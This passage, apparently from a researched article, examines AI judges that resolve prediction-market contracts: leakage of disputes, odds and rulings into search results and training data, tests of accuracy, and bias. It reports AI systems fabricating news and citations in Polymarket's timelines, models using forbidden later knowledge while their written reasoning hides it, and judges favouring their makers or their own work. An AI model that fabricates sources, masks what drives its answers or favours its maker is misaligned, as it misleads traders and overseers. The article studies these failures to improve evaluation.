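- Traders' comments may link to a useful photograph, but many of the people writing them have money on the answer.
- News stories quote the odds. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* covers a $16 million contract on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. The article reports purchases at 99 cents and above, several disputes and a final Yes, although the government had released no documents. Only the missing documents are evidence about the event.
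- Pages report proposed and final resolutions, including rulings on similar contracts.
- AI-written summaries mix all of these together, sometimes with invented facts.

Proposed resolutions are weak evidence in the cases that reach a dispute. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Polymarket and UMA records, found that more than half of the challenges were to proposals made before the specified resolution time. UMA put the share of disputes about timing at 80% in June 2025. Final resolutions can also be wrong, as when the market on Ukraine's minerals deal resolved Yes.

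Some pages about the dispute contain the evidence, so a judge can't discard them all. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reports Strategy's regulatory filing on the sale, but also that traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the market as No. A careful judge would use the article to find the filing and ignore the proposals rather than count them as two findings against the sale.

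The contract's page also contains material the judge needs, such as clarifications of the rules. Polymarket publishes these clarifications on a blockchain bulletin board too, so a program could fetch them without opening a page that shows the price.

Sometimes a search returns only forecasts. One of Kota's contracts was on whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March and the end of 2025. The search found ten pages of forecasts from 2023 and 2024 but no index values. All three of his models answered No, but the index had passed that level.

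### The AI-written timelines on Polymarket

Polymarket publishes AI-written news timelines on its contract pages. Each entry describes a piece of news and explains how it moved the price. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism examined these timelines in August 2026 in CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*.

The researchers downloaded every timeline on a market with at least $1 million at stake, a total of 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. They found 353 web addresses that the timelines presented as Associated Press stories and sent the list to the agency. A spokeswoman confirmed that none were authentic. Real AP addresses contain an item ID, and these did not. Almost a third of the markets with entries had such links, and the errors were concentrated in election markets.

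On the market for the 2028 presidential election, one entry was headed "Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announces a run for president in 2028". It carried the AP logo and linked to a page that does not exist. Six weeks later, another entry reported that a severe fundraising shortfall had cut her price by 40 percent. Its link was also dead, and the address misspelled her name. She had never announced a run. Other entries reported that Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September, though the election was not due until November 2026. Some links led to real but unrelated sites. For example, a "Reuters" citation opened a local sports radio station's page.

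Polymarket did not respond to the researchers' detailed questions. According to a notice beside the timelines, they are experimental and play no role in how the market resolves. But an outside judge's search could return an extract of the timelines without the notice.

The published counts do not establish how common errors are in the timelines, which CJR describes as "saturated with hallucinations". The 353 false addresses are equivalent to about 0.5% of the entries, but that figure covers only false links to one news agency, and the researchers also found other kinds of error. They did not test whether any AI judge had read the timelines.

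Explanations of price movements are a particular danger because they can attribute real movements to false news. If an entry attributes a fall in a candidate's price to a withdrawal that never happened, a judge could still read about the withdrawal even if its sources contain no odds. The study does not establish whether the software invents events to explain price changes, but if it does, traders' expectations are reaching the judge as news.

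### One claim on several pages

The study also shows how one claim can look like several. On 23 May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the United States and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement. Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network, presented this as a completed deal. A Polymarket timeline then reported the deal, apparently drawing on Pravda Trump, which it linked to while crediting the *Financial Times*. A judge that found both pages would seem to have two sources, one of them a respected newspaper, for a single false claim that the newspaper's own article contradicted. CJR counted more than a thousand citations of the same network across Polymarket, dozens of them credited to other outlets.

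Copied pages can make a judge overconfident. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, and a page reporting a deal is four times as likely to appear if there is a deal as if there isn't. One such page raises the probability of a deal to 80%, and three independent pages raise it to 98%. If the second and third pages copy the first, the probability should stay at 80%, but a judge that treats each page as independent evidence will report 98%.

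People can produce the same effect without AI. Popular Information's *The "truth machine" is lying to you* describes a false rumour that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require identification at city-owned grocery stores. After the rumour had spread widely through right-wing media, Polymarket repeated it from its main X account on 3 August 2026. The post got 19.6 million views, and Polymarket used the attention to promote a contract on whether a city-owned store would open. An exchange can therefore add to the apparent confirmation of a false claim.

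Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. Kota gave his three models identical packets, so one false page could mislead all three.

### Perplexity on both sides

According to UMA, Polymarket also added Perplexity summaries to its site in August 2024 and later put summaries from xAI's Grok on market pages. UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot searched with Perplexity too, so Perplexity could have opened a page containing its own earlier summary while searching for the bot. Even if that never happened, agreement between a Perplexity summary and the bot's answer would be weak confirmation, because the same service may find the same pages and make the same mistakes.

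None of this shows that the bot ever read such a summary, and the two products may have used different models and instructions.

The bot's filter for sentences without links might not have caught an invented story, since the Ocasio-Cortez entries had links. A false sentence with a dead link passes the filter unless the program also opens each link and compares the page with the claim.

### Why date limits leak

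One way to keep the dispute out of the search results is to restrict the search to pages from before it began. Researchers who test forecasting models have measured how well such limits work.

The largest of these measurements comes from El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages dated before the question opened, collecting about 100 from Google and nearly as many from DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

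| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model's ratings exactly matched human ratings for 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were by one step on the scale. These question-level figures overstate how often a judge that reads ten pages would encounter a leak, because they count a question even if only one of roughly a hundred pages contains a leak.

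El Lahib and colleagues identify four ways in which later information gets through:

- Editors update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a limit set in November 2021, but it listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles have new material around them. A 2016 story had a box of related articles that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates are wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
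- An omission can give away the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 included no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened.

The leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, no better than its score without search. Its score improved to 0.129 when it read pages that revealed the answer outright, and to 0.108 when it also read pages that came close. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the difference between those two scores to corroboration from the additional pages. That would fit the danger of copied claims, but the evidence is weak because the difference is small and adding weaker clues brought the score back to 0.128.

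Later events can affect search results even when every page is correctly dated and has not been edited since, because today's search engine chooses which old pages to show. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although that date became politically famous only in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues regard such examples as strong hints rather than proof. Similarly, a search for Zelenskyy's clothes could favor old pages that became popular only because traders argued over them.

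*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of defence for forecasting systems: a date limit on the search, a language model that checks the content of each page, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites that would settle the question. An AI judge could not use the last layer, because it has to read the source named in the contract, which the layer would block.

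Checking the content of search results, as well as their dates, makes a large difference. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 forecasting questions under different search conditions. One model, Kimi K2.5, scored 41 out of 100 without search, 58 with a date limit and a content filter, and 73 with the date limit alone. Across the four models, removing the filter added between about 13 and 16 points. Some of that gain was legitimate, because the filter discarded more than half of the search results, including acceptable ones such as published schedules. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained facts from after the date limit.

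These filters detect facts from after a cutoff date, but not disputes. A page with last week's odds would pass if the cutoff were yesterday. It is also hard to choose a cutoff for a live judge. A search that stopped at the deadline of the Strategy contract would have missed the company's filing, which came a day later. In the suit case, the ruling on the Berlin outfit came before Zelenskyy went to The Hague, so any cutoff late enough to include the new photographs would also have included the old ruling. Date cutoffs are therefore more useful for testing judges on past contracts than for shielding them from live disputes.

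### Planted sources and live cases

Traders with money on a contract also have a motive to deceive the judge deliberately, by publishing misleading text or interfering with a source. Hall's view that a judge's sources are hard to corrupt is plausible when many independent outlets cover an event, but much less plausible when the contract depends on one obscure source. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris that relied on a single airport sensor. In April 2026 the sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. The authorities were investigating possible tampering.

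Kota suggests that disagreement within a panel of models might reveal a planted page, though he did not test this. If the page convinces two models out of three, the split vote can trigger human review, but there is no split to notice if it convinces all three.

No published case appears to show a live AI judge citing its own market's page as evidence for a verdict. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few such judges have operated in public, and Kalshi's Harrison works inside the company. UMA's bot is the best place to look for a case. It had processed more than 3,000 markets by June 2025, and its posts on X linked to a dashboard with its prompts and logs. Searching those logs for links to Polymarket would show how often the bot cited the market it was judging.

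## When the question, the answer or the judge's own maker is in the training data

An exchange can switch off an AI judge's search tool, but it cannot easily remove what the model learned in training. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a dispute began before the cutoff, the model may lean towards one answer before anyone shows it the evidence.

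### The suit contract at four cutoffs

The dispute over Zelenskyy's suit began on 25 June 2025, the day after he appeared in The Hague, and ended with a No on 8 July. The table shows how a judge might lean depending on where its training cutoff falls in this timeline. These leanings are inferences from what people had published by each date, not measurements.

| Training data ends | What the model could have learned | Likely push |
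|---|---|---|
| Early June | Forecasts, and a ruling on an earlier outfit | No |
| Night of 24 June | The first reports from The Hague | Yes |
| Early July | The argument between traders | Either way |
| Late 2025 | The official resolution | No |

A model with an early June cutoff would predict No, as traders did in April when they priced Yes at around 6 cents. On a question of fact, such a prediction is useful when there is little evidence, but it can become outdated. Suppose a report is 20 times as likely to appear if an event happened as if it didn't. A judge that still starts from 6% reaches only 56% after reading the report. If later news had already raised the chance to 50%, the right answer would be 95%. In the suit case, the prediction was no use even when it was current, because a forecast of what Zelenskyy would wear has no bearing on whether the jacket he wore in June was a suit.

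By early June the model could also have learned of UMA's ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit. Following precedent makes rulings predictable, but it repeats any mistake in the first ruling. Later press accounts disagreed about which outfit had set the precedent. The Defiant reported that Zelenskyy had worn it at a meeting in Rome with the US vice president, JD Vance, not in Berlin. Craig, writing for DL News, dated a similar outfit to February and on 2 July corrected the date to May. A model trained on the uncorrected copy could repeat the wrong date.

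A model with a training cutoff on the night of 24 June would have seen only reports of the event. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* lists the New York Post, the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times among the outlets that described the clothes as a suit or a "suit-style" outfit. Such reports would push the model towards Yes. They would also help it judge, since the criteria named credible reporting as the source, but a model that retained only the gist might lose the difference between "suit" and "suit-style". Few if any real models could have seen the reports without the dispute, because the dispute began within a day.

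By early July the training data would have included the argument, and the side with more text need not have the stronger case. Polymarket Guide reports that Yes never traded above 20 cents in the final window, despite intense debate on social media. It suggests that many of the vocal Yes supporters were new to the market. A model trained on their posts could lean towards Yes, while one trained on articles quoting the odds could lean towards No. This influence is mostly harmful because repeating an argument adds no evidence, though some posts contained useful links or definitions.

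A model with a late 2025 cutoff could repeat the official No without analyzing any photographs. This would raise its *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which its answer matches the official resolution, but it would help traders only if the ruling was right. The model could also have learned the wrong result, for instance from The Defiant's mistaken report of an initial Yes.

### Why a newer model's agreement proves little

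Suppose UMA's voters are right on 80% of disputed contracts, and a second judge is right 90% of the time, with mistakes that are independent of theirs. If the second judge agrees with one of their rulings, the chance that the ruling is right rises to 97%. If it only repeats the ruling from memory, the chance stays at 80%. If it repeats rulings half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement raises the chance to 87%.

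Disagreement with a ruling is more informative than agreement. A judge that sometimes repeats rulings from memory can disagree only when it has worked out its own answer, so its disagreement counts as much as an independent judge's. In this example, disagreement from either judge lowers the chance that the ruling was right to 31%. The calculation assumes that memory can only make a judge more likely to agree with the ruling, but in the suit case the training data would also have included many complaints that the ruling was wrong.

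The same problem affects tests of AI judges on old disputes. Wen and colleagues report that the answers of models with web access matched UMA's final resolution in 89.58% of disputed cases. UMA had already ruled on all of them, so the models could have worked out the answer, reproduced it from training data or found it online.

If an exchange commits to a judge model before trading starts, the model cannot have learned the ruling, but its training data will be out of date when it has to decide. For example, a judge chosen in January might have to decide in December which company has the best AI model, even though the leading candidates did not exist when it was trained. It might then dismiss an accurate report about them as a mistake. Supplying current documents reduces this problem, provided the judge gives them more weight than what it learned in training.

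### Telling a model to disregard what it knows

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to ignore anything it learned after a certain date. Researchers have tested such instructions mainly so they can use old questions to measure how well models forecast.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. Every model could have learned the answers to 201 of them, which had resolved before the earliest model cutoff. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets. They did better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

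The older questions were not much easier for human forecasters, whose Brier scores were 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one (lower is better). Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models scored similarly on questions that neither could have learned about.

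The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that models memorize events more firmly when the press covers them heavily. If so, the instruction would work worst on famous disputes, such as the one over Zelenskyy's suit.

A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether the model obeyed the instruction to ignore later events. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), yet 98.8% of their explanations did not mention later events. Some failures were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications it was supposed not to know about. The evidence is weaker in another case, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire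 between Russia and Ukraine by 2024 and explained that such ceasefires are rare. The researchers regard this as a justification for an answer the model already knew, but a well-informed person in 2022 might have said the same. The difference in scores is much stronger evidence of whether a model obeyed than any single explanation.

Telling a model to ignore a fact works better when that fact is the answer than when it only influences the answer. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as of an earlier date. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who the US president was, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had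 not yet happened. Similarly, an AI judge can easily avoid mentioning the suit ruling, but the ruling may still affect how it interprets the photographs.

Better prompt wording helps models keep to an assigned cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first state the cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a selection of the same cause-and-effect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that models trained to reason succeeded on about 50% to 70% of such questions, far more than ordinary models did.

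The three studies are hard to compare because they used different models and measured different things. Asai and Gao checked whether the model gave an answer that was consistent with the earlier date. Li and Wang checked whether forbidden knowledge still made the model's forecasts more accurate, which is closer to what matters for a judge. None of the three tested a model that had to ignore a ruling while examining the evidence behind it.

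Removing the knowledge from the model is also unreliable. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods on three models. Much of the supposedly erased knowledge came back when the prompt emphasised the relevant keywords, while more destructive methods damaged the model's general abilities. A judge's prompt would contain many of those keywords because it has to quote the contract.

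### Can human judges do it?

Courts have relied on similar instructions for much longer. In a trial without a jury, a judge who excludes evidence must usually decide the case as if she had never seen it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can do this, using questionnaires at five conferences for American judges. In all but one of the fictional cases, some judges read only the admissible facts. Others also read something inadmissible, and either saw a reminder of the rule or decided themselves whether to exclude it. In the remaining case, about a police search, some judges decided whether to grant a warrant beforehand, and others decided whether to admit what the police had found without one.

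The table compares the judges who never saw the information with those who saw it and should have ignored it.

| Information to ignore | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 in failed settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Demand for $10 million in failed settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | 55.6% ruled for him | 29.2% |
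| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Sentence of 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in the search | 23.9% found the search justified | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

All the differences in the table were statistically significant except those for the search and the confession. In another scenario, an old fraud conviction lowered a plaintiff's average damages by 12%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The study could have missed small effects where it found none. For the search, it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

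Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges deliberately broke the rules to reach results they considered just, because justice gives no obvious reason to award less after a low demand and more after a high one. They are less sure why judges managed to ignore the search results and the confession. One possibility is that higher courts are more likely to review those rulings. If so, the prospect of review might also help the human voters and staff who settle contracts ignore information they shouldn't use, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a model.

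The settlement demand, like a market price, is a number that contains some information and pulls the decision towards it. But the experiment cannot show that models and people fail for the same reason. The human judges had also just read the information, whereas a model may have learned about a ruling from thousands of pages in training.

Similarly, instructions to jurors reduce but do not eliminate the effect of inadmissible evidence, according to a review of many experiments quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. Instructions to disregard evidence favouring the prosecution worked less well when they gave no reason for excluding it. Researchers could easily test whether giving a reason also helps AI judges disregard information.

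Wistrich and colleagues recommend that courts use different judges for settlement talks and for the trial. Some of the judges they tested wrote that they would step aside from the case with the lawyer's recording. An exchange could likewise choose a model whose training ended before the dispute, though that model would have the stale knowledge described above.

### When the contract is about the judge's maker

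A model might also favour its maker, which matters if the contract is about AI companies. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* leaves little room for this. The contract resolves according to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and the final tie-break is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI if they were still tied. A judge only has to read the ranking correctly. But if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable, the contract resolves by "another resolution source", which the rules do not name. The judge might then have to choose between rankings with different winners, one of which could be its own maker.

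Most of the evidence on *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own work, comes from models that grade text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

The main objection is that a model may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it, not because the answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge picks both equally often, it has shown no preference for itself. The paper repeated four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, and found that difficulty with the questions explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results were no longer statistically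 significant. Some bias remained. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more often than another model's.

Models may favour work that they are told is theirs, even if they do not favour work they recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then grade one another's choices. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not reveal who had made a choice. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Self-preference returned when the choices were labelled. Whether or not the label was true, choices marked as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and the same choices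 marked as another model's averaged about 4.5. This matters for contracts on AI companies because the question usually names the judge's maker.

Three studies have tested the effect of company names more directly.

- *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred the company linked to whatever identity the researchers gave them. A false identity reversed the preference, and a model told that it was the fictional "Kingo" preferred Kingo's fictional maker.
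- *Value Leakage* (2026) asked for the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied which company the question tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3.2% higher when the company was Anthropic, its maker. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went about 3.9% lower for Google.
- *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined how models respond to news of controversies involving AI companies. On a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means complete favouritism towards the maker, xAI's models scored 0.15.

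These results give little reason to expect a false answer when the contract depends on a clear number. They measure preferences, forecasts and the tone of responses, and the effects on forecasts are small and differ in direction. A small bias could still decide a close question, such as whether a limited preview counts as a release or whether a company's admission counts as confirming a security breach.

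An exchange can avoid using a model to judge contracts about the model's own maker. Kalshi's Harrison runs on Anthropic's Claude, so Kalshi could use another company's model to check a contract about Anthropic. But a competitor's model may have the opposite bias, since Chae and colleagues found that judges also marked down work labelled as another model's. Replacing company names with letters might help if the judge only reads documents the exchange supplies, but not if it has to search the web.

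A judge could also favour related models in contracts that have nothing to do with AI. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on these answers and had the three original models judge the students. For each pair of judges, they measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the pair's average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gave its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50% and the excess 20%.

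The average excess was 24% to 28% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, depending on the type of student, but close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. A score near zero does not prove that two judges are fair, because the measure cannot detect a bias they share. The effect was strongest on subjective questions and grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model. The researchers warn that similar problems can arise when one model is built from another or both belong to the same family.

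An AI judge may read a news summary, a trader's argument or an earlier verdict that a related model wrote. If the familiar style makes the text more persuasive, the judge may wrongly treat it as better evidence. This has not been shown for market rulings, where a judge can check a claim against its source instead of grading the writing. The risk is greatest in disputes over meaning, where the judge has to decide which argument is better.

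## How accurate single models and panels are on real markets

Exposure to a dispute can distort an AI judge's verdict and still raise its test score, because a judge that has seen the official ruling can repeat it. Published scores range from about 60% to more than 99%. Much of that range comes from which contracts the testers chose and what the models could see, so a score means little without those details.

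### Single models on ordinary markets

In March 2025 Chainlink published results for 1,660 Polymarket contracts, each with more than $100,000 in trading. Its system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched the official resolution on 89.3% of the contracts. The rate was 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics.

Sports contracts are easy because the game has a clear end and an official source states the winner. Many of the errors on other contracts involved time. The system struggled with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, because the judge has to count dated events and no news story gives the total. Explicit dates in the question helped, though Chainlink doesn't report by how much.

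All of these contracts had settled before the test. Chainlink mentions no date limit on the search and no check on whether GPT-4o had learned the outcomes in training. Kota points out the missing training check, and adds that heavily traded contracts get heavy press coverage, which makes them easier to judge. The 89.3% is best read as how often the system could recover a result that was already public.

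UMA tested its Optimistic Truth Bot on live markets, which is a better design in one respect, because training data can't contain rulings that haven't been made yet. The bot's overall accuracy was about 78%, or 95% when UMA excludes "Too Early" and 50–50 cases. Since most of the shortfall came from caution, the 95% seems to cover only the contracts on which the bot answered Yes or No. If so, it gave those answers on at most 82% of all contracts (0.78 ÷ 0.95).

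The bot was most accurate on sports and asset prices, at 99.3%, because it could fetch the data directly. On contracts about whether someone would say a certain word, its accuracy was 72%, even with "Too Early" cases excluded. Those contracts required it to find the right video, obtain a usable transcript and count how often the word was said. UMA says an earlier prototype of its own was only about 60% accurate on Polymarket questions, mainly because it could not reliably find up-to-date information.

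In a live test, the model can't recall the outcome from its training data, but the market can still influence its answers. The bot waited for human proposals and checked its answers against the price, so its score partly measures how well traders and proposers did.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, compares Chainlink's 89.3% with an accuracy of 98.2% for human answers to UMA's oracle. The comparison is misleading because 98.2% is, by UMA's own account, the share of proposals that nobody disputed, so it counts undisputed wrong answers as correct. UMA also estimates that only 0.4% of proposals face a real challenge to their accuracy, since most disputes are about timing, but this figure also counts objections rather than errors. Human proposers may well be more accurate than the models, but showing this would require testing both on the same contracts.

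### Easy contracts and high scores

Most contracts are not hard to judge. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's settlement records from the blockchain and counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. On an unfiltered sample, a judge that got every disputed contract wrong and all the others right would still score about 99%.

A model's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of topics. Suppose a model is right on 99.7% of sports contracts and 85% of everything else. It scores 89% if sports make up 30% of the sample and 94% if they make up 60%, without judging any better. An exchange can use an average over all contracts to estimate how many errors to expect, but can learn almost nothing from it about how well the model judges disputes.

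### Disputed markets

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only disputed contracts, 259 in all. They told their five models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, and asked each model three times.

| Model | Agreement with the final resolution | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
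| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four contracts separate the top three models, too few to rank them. Consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. In the last two rows, the search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer more reliably than the ordinary version but agreed with the resolution less often.

The date limit existed only in the prompt, so these models could still have found the ruling online or remembered it from training. The study doesn't measure how often they did.

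"Disputed" contracts also include easier cases than the word suggests. Wen and colleagues kept every contract with at least one dispute and a final resolution, and their example of a typical history is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Polymarket's token holders vote only after a second dispute, so a contract with that history never reaches them. For such contracts, the models' answers were compared with a second proposal that nobody challenged. Many first disputes concern proposals made too early, and the answer may be obvious once the event has happened. Wen and colleagues don't separate contracts that went to a vote from those that didn't, so the agreement rate on contested rulings could be well below 90%.

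### Why agreement with a vote is not accuracy

Where voters did decide, their ruling is an uncertain measure of the truth. Liu and colleagues write that when the vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct outcome. A Wall Street Journal analysis published in Mint found that at least one voter had money on the contract in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. But even honest voters can be wrong, and comparing a model's answers with their votes cannot show when they are.

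A judge's rate of agreement with official rulings can leave its accuracy very uncertain. Suppose the rulings on a set of Yes-or-No contracts are right 90% of the time, and a judge agrees with 90% of them. The judge is right on every contract if it disagrees only where the rulings are wrong, but on 80% if it disagrees only where they are right. A judge that agreed with every ruling would have a higher agreement rate than either of these, but would be right on 90% of the contracts.

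Researchers can narrow this range by having people check the disagreements without telling them which answer was official. That works for disputes about facts. In a dispute like the one over Zelenskyy's suit, careful checkers might also disagree, and researchers may have to conclude that the contract had no single right answer.

### A judge that only copies the price

Any test of an AI judge should include a simple baseline that answers Yes if the last price before the ruling was above 50 cents and No otherwise. Although this baseline uses only the price, it would do very well on routine contracts and perhaps on disputed ones too. Yes traded at about 4 cents on the day before the suit contract's final vote closed, so the baseline would have answered No, matching the ruling.

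Suppose the price rule had matched 240 of the 259 resolutions in the Wen study, while the best model matched 232. The model's 90% would look much less impressive. If the two disagreed on 20 contracts, the official ruling would have matched the price rule on 14 and the model on 6. Those 20 would be the only contracts on which the model added anything traders had not already expected. People should check them by hand, since an official ruling may agree with the price for the wrong reasons.

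These numbers are invented because none of Chainlink, Wen and colleagues, or Kota reports such a baseline. It is easy to collect, as long as the price is taken before the ruling becomes known, since a later price just reflects the result.

### Spotting hard contracts in advance

An exchange might accept a judge with a modest score on disputes if the exchange knew beforehand which contracts to withhold from it. But even the best model that Wen and colleagues tested, with 57% accuracy, failed to identify about two thirds of the contracts that ended in dispute.

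GPT-4o scored 40%, worse than guessing. The test included more than a thousand contracts, so that score is too far below 50% to be bad luck. Reversing its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models. The rules and dates therefore carry some information about which contracts will cause trouble, contrary to what the researchers inferred, but the models used it incorrectly. For now, an exchange has to rely on warning signs that appear when the judge gives its verdict.

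### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

Kota (May 2026) looked for such signs by having three models judge each question. The 1,189 questions came from Kalshi markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training cutoffs. About two thirds were on politics, sports or entertainment. The judges were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. Each gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.

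| Judge | Agreement with Kalshi's resolution |
|---|---|
| Always answering No | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% |
| Panel, majority vote | 82.9% |
| Panel, votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Panel after a debate | 76.1% |

Weighted voting by the panel beat the best single model by only 1.01 percentage points, or 12 questions. Kota calls the improvement statistically significant, but the tests he reports compare the panels only with one another, not with a single model. Weighting the votes instead of counting them equally changed eight verdicts, seven of them for the better, which could easily be chance.

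The 1,189 questions also aren't fully independent, since they come from only 703 markets. The set has two questions for each of 486 markets, such as whether one company would go public and whether another would. The weighted panel got one right and the other wrong in 14% of those pairs. On an exchange, traders could exploit a judge that treats related contracts inconsistently.

Accuracy depended far more on the topic than on the voting method. The weighted panel scored about 93% on sports and 91% on elections, but 79% on politics, 66% on cryptocurrency and 58% on companies. On elections, one model scored 95% by itself, and the majority sometimes overruled it when it was right.

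It is hard to tell whether the models had seen the outcomes. Their training data should not have contained them, but the search covered pages up to a day after the resolution, and some of those could have reported Kalshi's ruling. Kota intended the date filter to isolate reasoning from retrieval. It does exclude later summaries, but ending it just before the ruling would have made the test cleaner.

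### How the panel went wrong

Kota sorts the errors into five types, which he illustrates without counting how often each occurred. One arises only in debates. The others can affect any panel:

- *Retrieval failure*: the search misses the decisive fact. Ten pages listed hosts of *Saturday Night Live* but not Glen Powell, so all three models wrongly concluded that he had not hosted.
- *Temporal reasoning error*: the models misread what the dates of their sources imply, as when they answered No on the S&P 500 contract because they had only old forecasts.
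- *Hallucination*: a model invents a fact or a rule. Asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, one model looked for a performer of that name.
- *Shared bias*: the evidence is there, but all the models misread it in the same way.

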